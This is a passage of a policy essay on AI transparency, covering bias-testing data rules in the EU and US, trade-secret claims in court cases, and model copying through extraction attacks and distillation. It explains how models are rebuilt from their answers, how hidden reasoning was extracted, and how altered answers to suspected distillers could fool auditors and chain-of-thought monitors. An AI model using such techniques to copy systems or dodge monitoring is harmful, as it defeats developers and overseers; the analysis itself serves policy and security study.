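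Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained an exception that let developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from public services.

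The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep the exception narrow. The final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict access to the sensitive records, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. It must also keep them from "other parties". These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they make outside scrutiny harder. The restriction on sharing appears to prevent a company from giving the records to an independent auditor, and nobody can repeat the test after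 the records are deleted.

Article 4a also states that it creates no duty for the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have such a duty, but the same regulation postponed it to 2027 or 2028, depending on the system (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The AI Act doesn't stop a European company that meets the conditions from checking for bias, but for now the company can choose not to.

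### What American lenders may ask

In the United States, whether a lender may ask about race depends on the type of loan.

| Type of credit | Collecting applicants' race | Federal claims based on unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Required of many lenders | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
| Small-business loans | Required of covered lenders from January 2028 | Not available, according to the CFPB |
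| Car loans, credit cards and most other personal credit | Generally forbidden | Not available, according to the CFPB |

Mortgage lenders have to collect protected-class data so that regulators can look for discrimination. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record their race and sex based on their appearance or surname. Congress passed a law in 2010 that requires data collection for small-business lending too, and a CFPB rule (2026) sets the date when lenders must comply.

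For other consumer loans, the ban on asking about race has the same rationale as leaving race out of a model, but it also leaves the lender without the data for a direct comparison. Regulation B does let lenders ask about race for some "self-tests" of their own compliance. A lender that acts to correct any likely violations can keep the results from regulators and people who sue it. It loses that privilege if it discloses the results, so it has a reason to keep them secret.

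An executive order of April 2025 set out to eliminate the use of disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule published in April 2026, the CFPB declared that the credit law doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, no previous version of the regulation had included this position in nearly 50 years.

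The CFPB mainly argues that the law's text forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other civil rights laws. Earlier regulators had relied on the legislative history, which is hard to dismiss. By the CFPB's own account, a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such case.

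The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulations on these claims and leave the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). But repeal would not end liability under the Fair Housing Act (Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026). The Justice Department had already removed the disparate-impact provisions in December 2025 from its rules under Title VI, the law on discrimination by recipients of federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*).

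Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields, as Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' objections that a challenger could rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. The first objection is reasonable, since a lender's applicants may differ greatly from the general population. The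 association also complains that its members must now pay to check whether their underwriting produces uneven results, which implies that they can run such checks.

Testers can still measure everything they could before. But a car lender that finds a racial gap now risks less from federal regulators by publishing it, and has less reason to look for one.

### Confidential reports in Colorado

Colorado has tried to get insurers to test for bias without publishing the results. Its law SB21-169, passed in 2021, forbids them to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to explain to the state's Division of Insurance how they use such data. O'Shaughnessy reports that insurers were reluctant to ask customers about race, partly because the question might scare people away and partly because having the answers would weaken their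 defence that a model without race can't be biased. The Division therefore concentrated on a variant of BISG, which lets insurers test for racial gaps without asking customers their race.

Errors in such estimates could determine whether a disparity is investigated. A draft testing rule from 2023 would have required life insurers to investigate further when approval rates differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. If an insurer's estimates were as error-prone as those in the bank example, a true gap of eight points would appear as 4.8 points, too small to require further investigation.

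The Division treats insurers' submissions as proprietary. It can use them to regulate insurers but can't release them to the public. This protects customers' privacy and insurers' methods, but outsiders have to depend on an agency that oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff. The Division preferred to test outcomes partly because it was unlikely to have the resources to judge technical explanations. New York City's shallow reviews of its hiring audits are a reason to be cautious about relying on a single overstretched regulator. Colorado could reduce that risk by publishing each insurer's estimated gap while keeping the underlying records confidential, though this would require changing the confidentiality rules.

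### The fear of being counted

People have good historical reasons to fear records of race and religion. In the occupied Netherlands, population registers that included religion helped the Nazis find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed. In 1942, the US Army used census figures to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Those figures were counts for small areas, without names, so even releasing only totals isn't always safe. In 2013, a newspaper revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of more than 4,000 Roma, including children.

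A company's records are less dangerous than a state's, but a government can demand them, a thief can steal them, and the company can find new uses for them. A lender that collected data on applicants' religion to check for bias might later use it to target advertising. Some people also risk more by disclosing this kind of data. A job applicant who hides a disability or sexual orientation from an employer may not believe that the information will stay with the auditors.

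Defenders of collection can reply that a company doesn't need a register to discriminate, since anyone with a list of names and addresses can estimate race. The people a register might endanger are also often those an unchecked model might harm, as the Dutch students found. Many of the risks are manageable if a separate body collects the answers from only a sample, holds them itself, and deletes them after the test.

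Estimating race avoids a new questionnaire but raises another privacy problem. People can refuse to answer a survey, whereas BISG assigns them a probable race, possibly the wrong one, without their knowledge. Testers can limit the harm by using the estimates only to calculate group totals and never attaching them to a customer's file.

Neither approach works very well for small groups. BISG performs worst for Native American and multiracial people. A voluntary survey lets people decline to be counted, but if only 30 members of a group reply and 60% of them were approved, the true rate could easily be anywhere from the low 40s to the high 70s. A tester could narrow that range by pooling several years of answers, but would have to keep the records for longer.

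## The claim that trade secrecy rules out disclosure

Colorado's insurance regulator keeps insurers' submissions from the public because it treats them as proprietary. Many companies use similar reasoning to keep their systems from courts, regulators and the people the systems judge. Their argument has four premises:

1. Information about the system is a trade secret.
2. Disclosing the information would destroy the secret.
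3. Without such secrets, companies would invest less in building better systems.
4. The lost innovation would do more harm than the disclosure would do good.

Each premise has to hold for the particular information that someone wants to see.

### What the law protects

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It could be a recipe, a customer list, source code or a way of cleaning data. The holder doesn't have to register it, and the protection has no fixed term.

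Most technology companies can easily show that they guard their secrets. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law AB 2013, describes confidentiality agreements, access that ends when a project does, and simulated break-ins. Showing that a rival would profit from the information is harder. xAI argued that competitors who learned its data sources would rush to acquire the ones they lacked. In its example, many developers training a model on legal documents would use the courts' own websites, but one that also thought of Justia, a less obvious source, might build a better model.

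Trade secret law forbids people to misappropriate a secret, for example by stealing it or breaking a promise to keep it. Unlike patent law, it doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently or from reverse engineering the product, which means buying it and working out how it was made. A glue manufacturer can sue an employee who sells its secret formula, but not a chemist who buys a tube and analyses it.

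These limits usually end a secret. Cofone and Strandburg explain that, under the law, rivals are expected to take about as long to catch up as the inventor needs to recover the investment. They argue that this expectation often fails for systems that make decisions about people. A rival can't buy a bank's scoring model and take it apart. The model's decisions go to thousands of separate applicants, and only the bank sees all of them and learns who repaid.

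When an invention is hard to copy, the inventor has usually spent a lot on it and deserves a longer period of secrecy. But a bank collects repayment records as part of lending, so the data cost it little, yet others may be unable to get them. The bank could therefore keep its secret much longer than it needs to recover its costs. This reasoning applies less well to chatbots, which anyone can question as often as they like.

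### Which disclosures would destroy a secret

The value of a trade secret has to come from what others could do with it. A rival could use a lender's source code to build a competing product, but it couldn't build one from the lender's error rates for men and women. Those figures might still drive away customers, so a company may be tempted to call them a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg quote an earlier article by Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, who observed that companies have learned to stall requests by labeling embarrassing information a trade secret.

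Cofone and Strandburg think a company can usually also disclose the characteristics of its training data and the main choices in a system's design without harming innovation. This is less certain for AI developers, which compete partly by finding better data. Disclosing that a hiring model learned from ten years of one firm's personnel files gives a rival almost nothing useful, but a list of the best training data sources for a chatbot might save the rival months of searching.

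Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but showing it to someone with a duty to keep it confidential doesn't. Companies share secrets this way whenever they hire an engineer. xAI cites a court order in the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that training data are valuable secrets. The order is also a good example of safe disclosure, since it let the authors' side inspect the data on a computer with no internet connection.

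### Whether secrecy pays for innovation

Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy helps society only if developers couldn't recover their investment without it. When a public agency builds its own system, taxpayers have already paid for it, and there is no market in which a copier could undercut the agency. When an agency commissions a custom system, the developer negotiates a price that covers the expected cost, so it doesn't need secrecy to recover its investment.

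Commercial developers have protections other than trade secrecy. Copyright stops a rival from copying code, and a patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. The first company in a market may have customers who find it hard to leave. Some buyers also promise a supplier their business for several years, which rewards the winning design.

The two scholars accept that these protections may not be enough when a company develops a system for the market, or when a public body buys one largely off the shelf. Suppose a vendor spends $20 million on software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse and plans to sell it to ten counties for $3 million each. If the first county publishes everything, a rival with almost no development costs could offer the other nine the same thing for $1 million each. With only one sale, the vendor would lose $17 million,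 and other firms might decide not to build such software.

Even here, Cofone and Strandburg see a reason for some disclosure. They compare these systems to credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge well even after using them. The county doesn't learn what would have happened to a child if it had acted differently, so it may buy the software with the best sales pitch, in which case secrecy rewards investment regardless of quality.

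There is little evidence either way on how much secrecy encourages innovation. Cofone and Strandburg cite two studies finding that fuller disclosure in patents led to more follow-on inventions. But patent holders keep their exclusive rights after publishing, so these studies are weak evidence about companies that would have no such protection. The premise that profits from secrecy fund innovation is usually false for publicly funded systems. It is plausible for commercial products, but nobody has established how much innovation would be lost through disclosure.

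### The market for forensic software

*Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) examines the market for "probabilistic genotyping" software. Police laboratories often find DNA from several people mixed on a gun or a piece of clothing. The software estimates how much more likely the mixture would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if the suspect hadn't. This estimate depends on assumptions that experts can dispute, but vendors keep details of the software secret from defendants and even from the laboratories that buy it.

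Judges have mostly allowed vendors to withhold source code from defendants as a trade secret. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court refused a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, reasoning that "it would not be possible to market TrueAllele if it were available for free". But the defendant wanted an expert to examine the code, which is different from giving it away.

Siems and colleagues argue that neither of the usual reasons for trade secret law applies well to court-ordered disclosure of code. The first is to deter industrial espionage, which a court order is not. The second is to stop competitors from benefiting from work they didn't pay for. But a laboratory in this market mainly wants results that judges will admit as evidence. Judges rely on earlier rulings about the same product, so each ruling makes the next one easier to win. A rival with a copy of the code would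 still have to persuade the courts from the beginning.

One concern is that the police laboratories that buy forensic tools benefit directly when they help solve crimes, but only indirectly when they avoid a wrongful conviction. Defence lawyers are supposed to correct for this by challenging weak evidence, but they can't do so properly if the method is secret.

Perlin, who created TrueAllele, disagrees. In *Innovation and transparency for reliable forensic software* (2022), he compares trade secrets to the confidentiality between doctors and patients, which society protects because it does more good than harm. He argues that secrecy lets innovators develop and sell socially useful technology. This may be true of some products, but secrecy doesn't always seem necessary. Defence experts can inspect STRmix, a competitor developed by public laboratories in New Zealand and Australia, under a confidentiality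 agreement, and many American laboratories still use it.

The argument is weaker for software that is also sold outside the courts. A face-recognition company whose main customers are airports doesn't depend on judges' rulings, so a copied algorithm could cost it much more. That is a reason to restrict who sees the code, but the defendant still needs someone to check it just as much.

### How courts have handled secret systems

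In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the method behind a risk score used in sentencing to remain secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had mentioned his high risk scores from COMPAS. Northpointe, the tool's developer, refused to reveal how COMPAS weighted its inputs. The court decided that Loomis could adequately challenge the score by checking his own answers and criminal record. Those checks would let him correct wrong inputs but not challenge how the tool weighted them.

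The court did not order disclosure, and the case revealed none of the weights. But the court required future COMPAS reports to warn judges about the secrecy, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and concerns that the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. It also said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

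A federal court in Texas treated a similar secret differently in 2017. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a model that estimated how much each one had improved pupils' test scores, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. SAS, the software company that produced the scores, kept its code secret from the teachers and the district. When teachers sued, their expert got much more access to the code than any teacher would, and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

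The judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that they had been denied a fair process. He wrote that if a public agency uses secret algorithms in a way that violates due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". SAS did not have to publish anything, but the district might have to stop using SAS's scores to dismiss people. The district settled that October and agreed not to use such scores for dismissals as long as teachers could not verify them.

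New York City's DNA laboratory had a much weaker claim to secrecy, because it had written the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) itself, at public expense. The laboratory used the program in about 1,350 cases from 2011 but refused to give defendants the source code. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the laboratory to let the defence in a gun case examine the code under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and how they can use it. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation, which could change the result without the analyst knowing.

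The laboratory defended its program, although it had already switched to STRmix for new cases. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code.

FST's history influenced *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruling on access to TrueAllele's source code. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use the program's results, and its maker had offered the defence a supervised inspection on terms that the defence thought too restrictive. The state argued that reading the program's 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years. The court still ordered the state to provide the code and related documents under a protective order, so that the defence could challenge the program's reliability before a jury heard the results. The ruling decided only whether the defence could look for faults in TrueAllele, and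 did not identify any.

These cases are too few to show how often secret systems are faulty, and lawyers are most likely to challenge software they already doubt. But the cases show that checking a system's inputs, as Loomis could, is a poor substitute for checking its method. Confirming that the laboratory had entered the right sample, for example, would not have revealed FST's hidden function.

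Some lawmakers have tried to limit trade secrecy claims in criminal cases. Siems and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill to stop the builders and users of pretrial risk-assessment tools from claiming trade secrecy against a party to a criminal case. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 and again in 2021 would have ended the trade secret privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal trials, but it did not pass.

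### The European approach

The EU's Court of Justice gave a more general answer in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not pay. The agency resisted explaining how it had reached the assessment, citing trade secrecy. The information it did provide made the customer's credit look good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

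The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret.

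This takes the decision away from the company without assuming that its claim is false. It also means that somebody has to examine each dispute. The Austrian customer had already won before the data protection authority and one court, and still had to go to another court to get the decision enforced. Such a slow process is of little use to someone who wants a phone this month, though other companies may learn from a few rulings what they have to reveal.

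### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, with no option to disclose confidentially any material they consider secret. xAI makes the strongest version of the industry's case against such a law, arguing that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so a state that forces a company to publish one takes the company's property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and AB 2013 offers no compensation.

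The company adds that the law involves no case-by-case finding that the public needs the information. It says that consumers care how well a model works, which they can learn from test results, and that competitors would be the ones to benefit from knowing about the data.

This view has precedents. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. xAI quotes the lead opinion's statement that a state wanting to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

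But the *Monsanto* decision also limits the claim. The case concerned test data that a pesticide company had submitted to the government, and the court found that a taking could have occurred only where the law at the time had promised confidentiality. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that this depends on what the owner could reasonably expect when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, so xAI has a fair complaint about Grok-1, which it first released in November 2023, before the bill existed. Its complaint about Grok-3 and Grok-4 is weaker because it released them in 2025, after the governor had signed the law.

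It is also unclear whether the law requires xAI to reveal any secrets. In December 2025 the company posted a short disclosure that it says reveals none. Sokhansanj points out that xAI's case would be much weaker if California accepted general summaries like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the company fears the state will demand more.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not claimed that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could use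 the information.

This puts a company in an awkward position, since it has to describe a secret in some detail to prove that it has one. Courts solve this by letting the company file the details under seal. xAI could still do so and try again.

xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish facts it would rather not. PPC Land reports that the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that this argument would succeed, but not a strong enough one to block the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a win for xAI on appeal could threaten many other transparency laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the opposing view, that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

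*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a decision for xAI would not settle whether California has taken the company's property. For now, developers still have to publish their summaries.

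### Disclosure without publication

Trade secrecy can be a good reason not to publish a commercial system's code or a detailed account of how its developer chose the data. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from everybody, because a developer can disclose a secret in several ways without making it public.

| Method | Who sees the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | The other side's lawyers and experts in a lawsuit | What they learn may stay sealed |
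| Confidential filing | A regulator | The regulator may lack the skill or staff to use it |
| Independent inspection | An outside auditor | The auditor may depend on the company for work |
| Summary or redacted document | Nobody outside the company | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Delayed publication | Everybody, after a fixed period | It comes too late for people the system has already judged |

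A law can combine these methods. Cofone and Strandburg favour disclosure in stages, starting with error rates and requiring more if these look uneven. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly lets regulators demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance, and only after documents and tests have proved insufficient. California's SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks, lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, and the state leaves such secrets out of its own public reports, as Sokhansanj notes.

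Companies can reply that confidential disclosure is still dangerous. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and read companies' earnings announcements before publication. The Commission later said that traders had made at least $4.1 million from the stolen information. An AI regulator that held many developers' code would be at least as attractive a target. An expert who inspects one company's system may later work for a competitor and can't forget what they saw. A court can't make a leaked secret confidential again, though the company may be able to sue whoever leaked it.

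Inspectors can reduce these risks by examining the code on the company's premises and taking no copy away. Courts can also temporarily bar an expert from working for competitors. Neither precaution is perfect, but the company already runs similar risks with its own employees, who know more and often leave to join rivals. The case for refusing any inspection is therefore strongest when the secret is very valuable and the decision has little effect on anyone, and weak when someone may go to prison.

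The greater disadvantage is that the public has to trust the inspector. When the state's auditors reviewed hiring audits, they found many potential problems that New York City's consumer agency had missed, and nobody would have known if the audits had been confidential. In the FST case, the protective order kept the code and parts of Adams's findings sealed for months, while other defendants whose cases had relied on the program could not use them.

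An inspector can avoid much of this by publishing the findings and keeping the code secret. Other defendants needed to know that FST sometimes dropped data without alerting the analyst, and how that might affect their results. Adams could have explained this in a page without revealing any code.

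## The claim that disclosure lets competitors copy a model

Developers have a serious technical argument that disclosure would help rivals, separate from the legal question of whether a company's secret deserves protection. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power, and a rival that copies the result avoids paying for the failed attempts. Researchers have rebuilt models using only their answers, and in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models. Developers can argue that if answers alone reveal this much, publishing the data, methods or reasoning behind them would reveal the rest.

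How much a rival gains from disclosure depends on which parts of the work it can then skip. A developer has to gather data, run experiments to find a training method that works, write the software and pay for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete, and finds that most of it is used for experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Disclosure therefore helps a poorer rival most when it reduces the computing power that rival needs.

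### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Early research on copying dealt with small models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed how to rebuild models that customers could query through two online services, BigML and Amazon. One method amounts to solving simultaneous equations. Suppose a lender's model multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability of repayment. A rival sets both inputs to 0 and gets 50%, which corresponds to a total of 0. Raising only the first input to 1 gives 73%, a total of 1, and raising only the second gives 27%, a total of -1. The constant is therefore 0 and the weights are 1 and -1. The rival has copied the whole model with three queries, and a model with 100 inputs would take 101.

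The obvious countermeasure is to return only the decision, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that this made copying less effective but did not prevent it. Copying could take up to 100 times as many queries, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

Some explanations reveal more than probabilities do. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied gradients, which show how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. For the lender's total, those amounts are the weights, so one explanation reveals all of them, however many there are. *SoK* (2026), a review of how explanations leak information, reports that a copy of a small image-recognition network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For larger image models, gradients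 reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

The same review covers counterfactual explanations, which show people what change would have altered the decision. When that change is the smallest possible, it marks a point on the border between approval and refusal. Attackers used such explanations to recover some decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than the 2016 method.

These results support the claim when anyone can get exact numerical explanations from a small model as often as they like. They are poor evidence that a competitor could copy a bank's model from the letters it sends to rejected loan applicants. Those letters contain no model weights, and the competitor would have to submit a false loan application to get each letter.

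Large language models are much harder to rebuild. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The models calculated scores for about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Once an attacker has collected enough sets of scores, every new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets needed equals the length of the internal list, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The researchers also found the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the same layer of that model would cost under $2,000.

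OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and the models are now obsolete. The researchers copied only one layer, which can't answer a question by itself, so nobody could have sold the copy. But they did cheaply obtain a design detail that a company might call a secret.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

A rival doesn't need a model's parameters if it can train its own model to behave the same way. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

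A model trained on another model's output can come close to its performance. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on R1's output scored 72.6%, according to Epoch AI. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough for this kind of training. Very small models learned much less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

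Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reported.

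In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations", and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. It said that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and accused Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, object that the agencies provided no evidence. The advisory does name the models that each company supposedly used, but its list for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released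 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released the original versions of both. The agencies may have meant later versions.

The evidence that distillation happened is stronger than the evidence that it explains most of China's progress. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output. But Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo models, doubts that distillation is crucial. His Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to make a meaningful difference to the later stages of training, but calls DeepSeek's share negligible. DeepSeek's share may matter more than that, because at Lambert's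 upper figure of 25,000 tokens per exchange it would have received 3.75 billion tokens, close to an amount that is enough to distil R1.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the biggest gains come from reinforcement learning. The model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, another model's output mainly helps it get started. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without that help, though less efficiently. Zyphra also uses distillation, so the developer has an interest in defending it. Anthropic has an interest in blaming distillation because it uses the accusations to argue for tighter chip controls.

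The best test so far came when American companies made distillation harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, which a person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the same week Z.AI released another new model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three times the size. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Moonshot began distilling those companies' models instead. Distillation therefore seems to save these companies significant time, but not to account for everything they achieve. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it cuts the computing power required several-fold, which probably wouldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

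Distilled models aren't always inferior, either. The White House said in April 2026 that they don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing, for example, the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 (*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, 2026).

The Chinese companies did this copying with answers that American developers were selling to customers, so they didn't need a transparency report. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored below 50 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and disclosing little about their data and methods didn't protect them. To prevent distillation completely, a developer would have to stop selling access to its model.

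### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Distillation does give developers a good reason to withhold one kind of information, the model's written reasoning. Many models reason at length before they answer, and a rival can learn more from the steps than from the answer alone. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes this reasoning as the most expensive capability to build and the one Chinese researchers most want. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed.

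When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it hid the model's full reasoning and showed users a summary instead. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google and Anthropic at first showed the full text and later switched to summaries. According to Interconnects, Google likely switched because it feared distillation. On its newest models, Anthropic also stops developers from editing the conversation around a passage of hidden reasoning, though it acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

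Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder for users to spot. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user explained that the reasoning often exposed a wrong assumption that the final answer didn't mention, sometimes because the user had left out crucial context. Google replied there that raw reasoning could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more during their reasoning. Safety researchers also want access to the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The developer can still monitor hidden reasoning, but outsiders can't check the results.

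Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. In August 2026, researchers showed how to extract it from closed models, as *What Is Reasoning* describes.

A single user who reads a few chains of reasoning is no threat to the developer. A rival can distil R1 with 4 billion tokens, which is 800,000 chains if each is 5,000 tokens long. Limiting how many chains each account can see wouldn't be enough, because a network of 24,000 accounts would need only about 33 per account. Developers could instead show the full reasoning to researchers and auditors whose identity they have checked, and let other users see it only for their own occasional problems.

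Other defences against distillation could make models harder to audit. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts, but an auditor who tests a model with thousands of nearly identical CVs would produce the same pattern. If a developer mistook the auditor for a distiller, the audit could measure altered answers without anybody outside the company knowing. An auditor could reduce this risk by registering with the developer, though the developer would then know which answers were part of an audit.

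### What open releases cost the discloser

Some developers already release their models' weights (trained parameters), which are the most useful thing to a copier. Anybody with enough computers can then run or adapt the model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The model ranked third in the world on one independent index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

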